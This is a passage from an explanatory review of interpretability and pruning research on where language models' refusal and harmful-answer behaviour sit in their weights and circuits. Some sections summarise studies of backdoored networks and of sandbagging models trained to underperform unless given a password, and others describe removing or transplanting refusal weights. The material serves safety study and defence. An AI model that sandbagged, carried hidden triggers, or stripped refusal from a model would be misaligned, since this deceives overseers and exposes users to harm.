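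This explanation doesn't fit every head. For example, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences. But if it holds for the backups, ablating the name movers recreates what happens on some normal inputs, when earlier heads have not copied the name. Backups that look dispensable on the test prompts could then be the main components for the task on those inputs.

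## Safety behaviour in the parts that look dispensable

Most benchmark questions contain nothing that a model should refuse. A component that matters only for harmful requests would therefore seem unimportant on them, and an engineer could prune it without seeing any loss in performance. A component that produces harmful behaviour only in rare circumstances would also seem unimportant, but pruning it would make the model safer.

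Three claims about this are easy to confuse:

1. Refusal, which models learn in safety training, rests on a small share of the parameters.
2. Pruning by the usual criteria damages refusal.
3. Harmful behaviour that appears only under rare conditions sits in parts that are idle on ordinary tests.

Each could be true without the others. Pruning might damage refusal, for instance, simply because it damages most things.

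### Transplanting refusal

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to locate refusal by copying weights between models. They paired each of two safety-trained models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, with a counterpart that had the same architecture but lacked the safety training. They then copied selected weights from each safety-trained model into its counterpart and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

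The experiment used up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, keeping only those that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The counterpart therefore starts at 0 refusals and the safety-trained model at 30.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
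| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 only | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison, but the MLP blocks also have about seven times as many weights as the attention heads in the Qwen design and four times as many in the Llama design. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen pair with 100 prompts, MLP weights restored 61 refusals and attention weights restored 8, a ratio of 7.6, so the two kinds of component did about equally well per weight. Most of the transferable refusal is therefore in the MLP blocks, but this doesn't show that refusal is concentrated in a small part of the network.

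Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination. Starting from the counterpart model, they repeatedly added the block that raised refusals the most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each pair on each benchmark. In both SGXSTest searches, though, those layers only tied with other blocks on refusals. Five of the seven Qwen blocks restored three refusals each, and none of the Llama blocks restored any. A tie-break that counted other safe answers decided the order. On the 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and the next best block, layers 20 to 23, restored 11.

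These shares are small. The 100-prompt search reached its peak of 64 refusals only after adding six of the seven blocks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the behaviour is localised in a few layers.

The blocks also interact strongly. In the Llama pair, copying layers 20 to 23 alone restored no TwinPrompt refusals, but when Zong and colleagues added them last, after the other seven blocks, refusals rose from 12 to 21. On SGXSTest, adding the same block seventh lowered refusals from 8 to 4. Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches. Some of these drops may be noise, because a score of 19 on 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 78%. On the 100 prompts, adding the last block lowered refusals only from 64 to 61. Always picking the best available block also tends to overstate a search's peak.

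Refusal also seems to depend on attention and MLP weights together. On SGXSTest, the two Llama hybrids with only one of these kinds of safety-trained weights refused 0 and 4 of the 30 prompts, while the full safety-trained model refused all 30. Most of those refusals therefore required both kinds, or other weights, such as the embeddings.

Copying weights tests whether they are sufficient to add refusal to another model, not whether refusal in the original model depends on them. For evidence of necessity, Zong and colleagues cite Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that refusal depends on a small, separable share of a model's weights. The two findings are compatible if refusal works partly like an AND gate, where each input is necessary but none is sufficient alone. A small set of weights could then be necessary for refusal while explaining very little of how the model computes whether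 to refuse.

The transplants transferred mistakes as well as the intended behaviour. On 100 harmless prompts, chosen by a similar filter, the Qwen hybrid with all the MLP weights refused 33, while the hybrid with the attention weights refused 2. In that pair, at least, Zong and colleagues found no clear division between the weights that cause refusals of harmful requests and those that cause refusals of harmless ones.

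### What a model needs in order to answer harmfully

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied how a model produces a harmful answer once refusal has failed. For each weight, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to write harmful answers if that weight were zero. They then removed the weights with the largest effect, except those that also mattered for following ordinary instructions.

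Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced harmful answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The reduction held under several kinds of jailbreak, techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Scores on knowledge, maths, coding and reasoning tests stayed largely intact. Instruction-following scores dropped the most, partly because the pruned models refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

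These weights look almost dispensable on ordinary benchmarks. The method makes this result more likely because it spares weights that ordinary tasks need, but it doesn't produce the result for every behaviour. When Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge, they could not separate that knowledge from other abilities. Removing random weights of similar size also didn't reproduce the effect on harmful answers.

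This is good evidence that a tiny set of weights can be necessary for a behaviour, but the set was clearly not sufficient. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed. Producing a harmful answer also requires the general ability to write sentences and recall facts. Models with those weights pruned could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and a little training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge had evidently survived.

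Safety training seems to produce much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues applied their method to successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which its developers released from each stage of training. In the early stages, harmful answers were separable from other abilities mainly because the model could refuse, and the separation collapsed once refusal was disabled. Once the model had learned to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, some separation remained even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. But if they are right, a description of the relevant weights before safety training would not apply afterwards.

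They also found that they could localise refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, while the ability to write harmful answers was spread more widely through the network. This result, from a different method, gives some support to the mid-network pattern that Zong and colleagues reported.

A second pruning study gives a much higher estimate of how many parameters must be removed. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's parameters, at least 3,000 times the share removed in the first study. The removed weights were more active during unsafe answers than during safe ones. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46%, so part of the gain in safety came from refusing more requests of all kinds. The model's score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 8.07 to 7.13.

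Most of the matrices that Si and colleagues pruned were in attention (18 of 27 in Mistral-7B), whereas Zong and colleagues found more refusal in the MLP blocks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and looked for different behaviours, but they make it hard to locate safety in one part of the network. The size of the relevant set also depends on the method used to find it and on how much other damage to the model the researchers accept.

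### Refusal after ordinary pruning

The evidence that pruning damages refusal is more direct. Dhoka and colleagues gave their four small models 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless prompts that sound unsafe. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% after losing two to seven layers.

When Dhoka and colleagues removed layers, refusal survived better than function calling or maths. The damage to refusal therefore looks like part of a general decline, and doesn't show that refusal sat in the layers that looked most dispensable. They chose layers by Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, rather than by testing the models' abilities, and they calculated it on examples that included refusals. Removing whatever least harms performance on a benchmark of ordinary questions might damage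 refusal more, because that benchmark would contain no information about refusal, but their experiment doesn't test this.

Some of the decline may also be less dangerous than it looks. Dhoka and colleagues used a program that counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases, and they didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful. A badly damaged model can fail to refuse and still write nothing useful. The program's labels matched a human reader's for 92% of 240 sampled answers, but it missed about one refusal in eight.

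Healing changed how often the models refused both unsafe and harmless prompts. Changes that reduced over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, often reduced refusal of unsafe prompts too. One healing mixture for Qwen2.5-1.5B contained no examples devoted to refusal, and the table compares the resulting model with the original. The balanced score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered.

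| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Pruned and healed without refusal examples | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

The healed model retained 99% of the original's safety by the balanced score, but it answered half of the unsafe prompts, while the original answered 3%. The score barely changed because the original had also refused many harmless prompts, and the healed model's gain on those almost exactly offset its loss on unsafe ones. When the model was healed on an even mixture that included refusal examples, it again refused too often, rejecting 59% of harmless prompts. Dhoka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusal rates on harmless and unsafe prompts separately.

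SmolLM2 changed in a similar way. It refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones after healing on an even mixture, but 43% and 8% after healing on a mixture chosen to maximise average recovery. The same layers were missing in both cases, so the healing data determined much of the difference, as they did for summarisation in the larger models that Shrestha and colleagues studied.

### Pruning that protects refusal

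If ordinary pruning removes refusal because its criteria don't measure it, adding a measure of refusal should help. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, using a form of pruning that skips different channels for different inputs. A channel is a single entry of a vector inside an attention or MLP block.

Beforehand, Patel and colleagues recorded how active each channel was on harmful and on harmless prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the system computes a small sample of its activations and compares them with both records:

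D = KL(p ‖ q_harmful) − KL(p ‖ q_harmless)

Here p is the distribution of activity across channels on the new prompt, q_harmful and q_harmless are the stored distributions, and KL is the same divergence that distillation minimises. A low KL means a close match, so D should be low when a prompt resembles the harmful examples. The paper's formula triggers protection when D is high, but its description says that protection applies when the prompt is closer to the stored harmful distribution, so the sign in the formula is probably a mistake. If the system classifies the prompt as harmful, it keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and chooses the rest by the usual importance score.

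With 30% of channels removed and the same amount of computation, the protected version of one model refused 57% of the harmful prompts, compared with 38% under the standard version of the method and 32% when channels were removed at random. The standard importance score therefore preserved refusal only slightly better than random removal did. The gain from protection was smaller in other models, with a relative gain of only 13% for Gemma 3 12B.

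Protection didn't simply make the models refuse everything. Using the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B as the reference, Patel and colleagues found that the protected version responded correctly to 85.8% of a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 82.0% for the standard version. The protected version also wrongly accepted fewer harmful prompts, 9.2% compared with 16.9%.

The success of this method doesn't imply that refusal has a small circuit. The method keeps 70% of all channels and reserves 30% of all channels for safety, so more than two-fifths of the channels it keeps are reserved for safety. Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include the refusal mechanism, but many of those channels may just represent the subject of the request.

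Pruning also affected how toxic the models' text was. On an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, Llama-2-7B reached 0.044 when the standard method removed a fifth of its channels, while the protected version stayed near the unpruned level of 0.0075. Qwen reached 0.08 with the standard method and stayed below 0.02 with the protected one. These scores are all low, and they fell again under heavier pruning. Patel and colleagues suspect they fell because the text had become flatter and less coherent, so a lower toxicity score after compression isn't always an improvement. Neither they nor Dhoka and colleagues measured social bias.

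### Backdoors and dormant units

The idea that dangerous behaviour can be hidden in idle parts comes mostly from research on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network during training, so that the network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers can plant backdoors themselves and, because they know the trigger, test whether a defence has removed them.

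*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on an earlier finding that backdoor triggers activate neurons that are otherwise dormant. The network has learned both its normal task and the hidden rule, which suggests that it had spare capacity. The paper proposes recording each neuron's average activation on clean inputs, then deleting neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall.

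They tried this on the last convolutional layer of three networks, stopping when clean accuracy had dropped by about four percentage points.

| Network | Trigger | Backdoor success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A sticky note on the sign | 98% | 35% |

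Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that were active on neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the backdoor stopped working while accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons that the normal task needed. The backdoor failed only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons.

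This is the clearest available demonstration that a component can look useless because the test leaves out the inputs it responds to. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed during either of the first two phases, so someone without the trigger couldn't have known when the backdoor was gone. A large group of neurons really was idle on everything tested.

Backdoors don't have to rely on dormant neurons, however. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make the hidden rule use the same neurons as the normal task, so pruning alone fails. They then combined pruning with brief further training on clean data, which in some cases reduced the backdoor's success to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. But this result is weaker evidence about where the backdoor was than success with pruning alone would be, because the extra training also changed the remaining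 neurons.

Their networks used neurons that output exactly zero for any negative input, so "dormant" could be taken literally. The MLP neurons in current language models such as Llama and Qwen rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold or use some other measure of importance.

### Backdoors in language models

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tested a similar idea in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, using BERT models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor made the models label negative reviews as positive if they had a particular sentence structure. Chapagain and colleagues removed the attention heads with the least influence on clean reviews, stopping before accuracy fell below 85%, and then trained the models again on clean data.

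After clean training without pruning, the model still mislabelled 41.7% of the negative reviews. Adding pruning reduced this to 31.7%, and using a higher learning rate instead reduced it to 33.4%. The difference between these two results is well within the variation between runs. For a second backdoor, triggered by literary style, the best of the six pruning methods gave 28.1% and the higher learning rate gave 28.2%.

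The experiment counts against the premise of Fine-Pruning, though not decisively. If the backdoor had been mainly in heads that were inactive on clean text, removing those heads should have weakened it much more than it did. But whole heads are coarse units, and a backdoor carried by a few MLP neurons would have survived the removal of any number of heads. Some of the remaining errors were also unrelated to the backdoor, since the model got about 8% of clean reviews wrong.

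*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) points out that earlier pruning defences mostly dealt with classifiers or encoder-only models such as BERT, which choose a label instead of writing text, so the defender only has to correct that label. A hidden rule in a model that writes long answers could involve a whole style or strategy, and may draw on much more of the network.

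*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports that backdoored networks were unusually sensitive to deliberate disturbance of their neurons. When disturbed, they tended to give the backdoor's target answer even on inputs without the trigger. The backdoor was therefore at least partly connected to normal processing, even though the picture of a dormant unit might suggest otherwise.

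*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added random noise to the weights of language models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Some were sandbagging because the prompt told them to, while others had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but small amounts improved the performance of these models. In 61% to 100% of single trials, depending on the model, the gain exceeded any that noise produced in the same model when it wasn't sandbagging. When the prompt contained the password, noise never helped.

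A plausible explanation is that whatever held the models back was more fragile than the ability it concealed. If so, the hidden part was the robust one, which is the reverse of a backdoor. The result also means that compression damage could in principle expose an ability as well as remove one. But the noise affected weights throughout the model, so the experiment doesn't locate the ability or the restraint, or show that either sits in parts that would look idle in an ordinary test.

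### Behaviour that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, someone installed or requested the hidden behaviour. The experiments don't show whether idle components would also contain a harmful behaviour that arose by itself in training and appears only in rare circumstances, which matters more for safety. Si and colleagues hypothesise that unsafe subnetworks left over from pretraining may activate only in rare but critical situations, but their tests measure ordinary unsafe answers, which their unpruned model gave more than a fifth of the time.

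The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Orgad and colleagues, on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad advice sometimes start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues used bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. They first identified weights that supported this misalignment, then removed those weights from a fresh copy of the model and trained it on the bad advice.

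The pruned models still learned to give the narrow kind of bad advice, but harmful answers spread less to other subjects. Pruning weights identified from one kind of advice often reduced the spread from another kind too. Pruning random weights did not reduce it, and neither did pruning the weights that support answers to harmful requests, so this spread and answering harmful requests seem to depend on different weights. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact.

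In this case, unplanned behaviour does depend on weights that other tasks can mostly do without. But the case doesn't fully support the claim, because the behaviour wasn't rare (it appeared in answers to open-ended questions) and Orgad and colleagues used examples of it to find the weights. An engineer who had no examples and pruned whatever was idle on ordinary tests might leave those weights in place.

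A fair test would begin with a harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that appears only under known, unusual conditions. Researchers would rank the model's components using ordinary tests that exclude those conditions, remove the lowest-ranked ones, and see whether the behaviour disappeared before ordinary performance did. Liu and colleagues could do this because they had planted the triggers. For an unplanted behaviour, someone must first discover the conditions that trigger it, and behaviours that are easy to find may not be typical.

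Until someone runs such a test, it would be a mistake to assume either that pruning removes unknown dangers or that those dangers survive in components that look idle. A dangerous behaviour that nobody planted might use the same components as ordinary tasks, since no attacker separated the two and both could rely on general skills such as planning.

### Spreading refusal on purpose

If refusal depends on a small set of neurons, damaging them can disable it. Several groups in 2026 have tried to make refusal sturdier by forcing more of the network to support it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) rank the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. With the highest-ranked neurons disabled, they train the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. They disable more of the list as training continues, until every neuron on it is off,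 and switch them all back on at the end.

To test the result, they searched the retrained models again for neurons that support refusal and removed those too, over several rounds. The table shows how harmful the answers then were, from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a fully helpful one. Each request is scored by its most harmful answer in any round, so further rounds cannot lower the average.

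| Model | Original, after 5 rounds of removal | Retrained, after 5 rounds | Retrained, after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Even after three times as many rounds of removal, the retrained models were much safer than the originals. They also refused more often when requests were worded misleadingly, which the training had not covered. Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4%, though the training data included other prompts from the same benchmark. Changes in general ability were mostly small.

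Some of the improvement came from the additional safety training alone. Dhoka and colleagues' healing results show how much refusal can depend on training data, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko checked for this effect on Gemma. The same training with no neurons disabled lowered Gemma's score from 0.71 to 0.52, and disabling random neurons gave 0.50. Disabling all the refusal neurons from the start gave 0.38, and disabling them gradually gave 0.23. With gradual disabling, more than half of the improvement therefore depended on removing the neurons that the model had relied on.

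Other methods differ in how they choose the neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeats the search at regular intervals because the important neurons change as the model learns. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use a single list throughout and report that further lists were unnecessary. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) disables the dominant neurons and also applies dropout, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group. In Qwen2.5-7B, different neurons took over refusal after each of two rounds of removal. This resembles the self-repair that Wang and colleagues found by accident in GPT-2 small, but here the training is designed to produce it.

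A simple case illustrates why dropout encourages spreading. Let m be the margin by which refusing outscores complying, and suppose n neurons contribute m/n each. If dropout switches off each neuron independently with probability p, then

average margin = (1 − p)m

variance of the margin = p(1 − p)m²/n

The average margin doesn't depend on the number of neurons, n, but its variance shrinks as n grows. With p = 0.1, the margin disappears 10% of the time if there is one neuron, but only once in ten billion times if there are ten. Training penalises a drop in margin more than it rewards an equal gain, so it favours solutions that spread the margin over more neurons.

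Spreading refusal may also make it harder to remove without damaging the model. *Mask2Shield* (2026) argues that if other parts of the network can support refusal, anyone trying to remove it has to delete more, and is more likely to delete parts that serve language and reasoning, which would make the model less useful for harmful purposes too. By the same reasoning, retrained models should lose less refusal when engineers compress them for ordinary reasons. This remains a prediction, because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested deliberate attempts to remove refusal, not compression.

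### Sturdier safeguards, less complete circuits

Redundancy makes a safeguard harder to break, but also harder to explain with a small circuit. Suppose refusal originally runs through one path, A, and retraining adds two others, B and C, so that any of the three can produce a refusal by itself. As with the OR gate, the circuit {A} is then still faithful but no longer complete, and a search for a small circuit would leave out B and C.

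Each path might instead add a third of the margin. A search could then find all three, but the circuit would be larger, and a researcher who studied only A would underestimate how firmly the model refuses. In both cases, a description of one small path does not predict what happens when that path fails.

In a model where refusal depends on A, an auditor who uses a circuit to check that safeguard can treat damage to A as a reliable warning. In the retrained model, the same damage might be harmless, and an intact A would not show whether B and C still work. The auditor would have to find all the paths and test them together.

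Nobody yet knows which of these arrangements the retraining produces. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't measure how widely refusal is spread after retraining, because current methods for finding the relevant neurons can miss some and wrongly include others. Their tests show that refusal survives the removal of many neurons, but it would do so whether the new neurons are duplicates or backups. Measuring the new neurons' direct effect on refusals in the undamaged model would help determine which they are.

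## How much of a model circuit studies cover

An auditor who found every path that produces refusal in a model would have explained only one of its behaviours. Small circuits can explain the whole model only if circuits for many tasks can be combined into an explanation of it.

A circuit study can cover too few inputs, too few behaviours, or too little of the computation behind a behaviour. The study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has all three gaps. It covers one behaviour on 15 sentence templates and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Finding circuits for more tasks would add behaviours, but each circuit could still cover too few inputs and too little of the computation.

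### Circuits that share most of their parts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice test of copying colours from the prompt, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They defined each task's circuit as the components that appeared in the circuits of at least half its prompts.

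They measured how consistent a circuit is across prompts by

consistency = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i. A circuit's specificity to its task was measured as the drop in accuracy from zeroing that circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from zeroing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means zeroing the other tasks' circuits hurts accuracy about as much, on average, as zeroing the task's own.

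They did all this with two methods of estimating importance, called EAP-IG and RelP, and again with individual MLP neurons as the units.

| Units and method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For every task except Boolean logic, removing the component circuit clearly did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and mix of components, so the circuits were mostly not arbitrary. But largely the same components matter for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One of these heads attends mainly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to whichever tokens are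 relevant to the task. These components resemble the universal heads that Bair and colleagues had to filter out.

In the two Gemma models, some of the overlap is unavoidable. Each has 26 layers and 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23 components, and EAP-IG picked MLP blocks almost exclusively. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18. Each MLP block in these models also has 8,000 to 10,000 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same block, and both circuits would include the whole block.

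Neuron circuits avoid this problem, but the task's circuit leaves out about 96% of the neurons selected for each prompt. A prompt's circuit contains 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, and typically only about 1,000 of them belong to the task's circuit. Those shared neurons are important, since removing them usually damages the task severely. Some of the others may be noise selected to fill the 10% quota. But the quota can't fully explain the low overlap, because neurons were much less consistent than components at every circuit size from 1% to 30%.

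Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in one Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than neurons. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Collecting circuits for more tasks would therefore be less useful than it sounds. If the circuits are made of components, the list of components would soon stop growing, because each new circuit would mostly reuse those already listed. The list could then look complete even if nobody had explained how the same components serve different tasks. If the circuits are made of neurons, nearly every new task would need another long list, because only the circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped much.

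Overlap between circuits is also weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects. But Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. They suggest that the shared parts may be general machinery worth studying in its own right.

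A circuit's components depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%.

### How the prompts shape the circuit

A circuit may not even cover all of its own task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, began by showing that a search can merge two mechanisms without any sign that it has done so. They used addition and entity binding, a task about objects in boxes like the one Wadhwa and colleagues used for distillation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they searched for a circuit on each task separately and on an even mixture of both, keeping 5% of the edges each time. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every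 edge ablated.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would get a good score and might then look for a single algorithm, even though the circuit contains two.

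The same thing could happen within a real task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, one indirect-object variant had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it remained faithful on related variants. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
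|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Some of the failures on that task were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

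Transfer in only one direction doesn't prove there are two mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant might contain everything the easier one needs, plus some extra edges. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Comparing edges would not have distinguished most of these cases, since the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions and 55% for pairs that transferred in one. Makou and colleagues' warning against inferring mechanisms from edges applies here too.

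Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges seem important for each one, then searching for circuits in each group. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method detects only the clearest differences.

They also warn that averaging over a dataset may only partly recover a mechanism that the model uses on few of the prompts. This could be the most serious gap for safety, because a search on typical prompts would tend to miss the mechanism behind a rare behaviour.

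### Explaining one answer at a time

One way to avoid choosing a dataset is to explain a single answer. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the circuit behind Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to individual MMLU questions, such as why a patient with sarcoidosis has developed leg pain. They scored each circuit by

score = 1 − min(|L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(M′)|, 1)

L(M) measures how strongly the model favors the right option over the wrong ones. L(C) is the same measure for the circuit, and L(M′) is the same measure for the model when the question lacks its key information. If L(M) is 0.5 and L(M′) is 0, a circuit with an L(C) of 0.3 scores 0.6. A circuit with an L(C) of 0.7 also scores 0.6, because exceeding L(M) counts as an error too.

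Circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges, or 1.3%, scored 0.6 on average. The standard search needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the model, to match that score. So a realistic exam question doesn't necessarily require a large circuit, even if a standard search returns one.

Wu and Barez got the smaller circuits by having another model paraphrase each question nine times. They built a circuit from each of the ten wordings and kept the one that scored best on the original question. Because they selected and evaluated the circuits with the same score, part of the 0.6 may be luck. They examined this possibility on the simpler indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For one prompt, 66 edges appeared in all of its 500-edge circuits and in the circuit for the whole task, which would be very unlikely if the search picked edges at random.

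Even so, 5,000 edges are too many for a person to read, and they explain one answer to one question. The method does not show which other questions the same edges would explain.

Anthropic's attribution graphs also explain one prompt at a time, but in units that people can often label. Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks that expresses their output as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Whatever the substitute gets wrong goes into an error term:

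MLP output = sum of active features + error

The error term makes the sum exact, but it has no interpretation, so any influence that passes through it remains unexplained. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even the successful explanations captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

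Even when the features are clear and the errors are small, an attribution graph gives the strength of each influence but not the function that connects one feature to another (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Nobody could therefore calculate the model's answer from the graph alone. The usual way of measuring influence can also underestimate it, for instance when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token and so barely responds to small changes.

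### Sparser models and smaller pieces

If small circuits don't describe ordinary models well, researchers can try to train models that are easier to describe this way. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss.

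Making the weights sparser made the models less capable, although making the models larger improved the trade-off. Gao and colleagues could not yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. As with distillation, explaining the new model doesn't automatically explain the model people already use, though Gao and colleagues report early results on linking the two.

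Bushnaq and colleagues instead split up the weights of an existing model. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction, v, in its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. Training favours needing as few pieces as possible, but requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the others is weakened or removed. Some of these combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

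The condition is strict because explanations of single prompts might otherwise not combine into an explanation of the whole model. Suppose someone invented a separate piece for each training example that gave the right output on that example and was never used on any other. Each example would then have a perfect one-piece explanation, but together the pieces would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Testing each example with all the other pieces removed would not reveal this. Adding the other pieces back in various combinations would, because they would interfere with the output.

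If the condition holds, and a set S₁ explains one prompt while S₂ explains another, then their union S₁ ∪ S₂ explains both prompts. Combining circuits into an account of a model requires this property, but the standard test of faithfulness doesn't check for it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2%, at each token. The pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, which is another reason to doubt that a head is the right unit of explanation.

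They then measured how well the pieces reproduced the model's predictions. The last column of the table gives the percentage of its total training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the pieces did.

| What they ran | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
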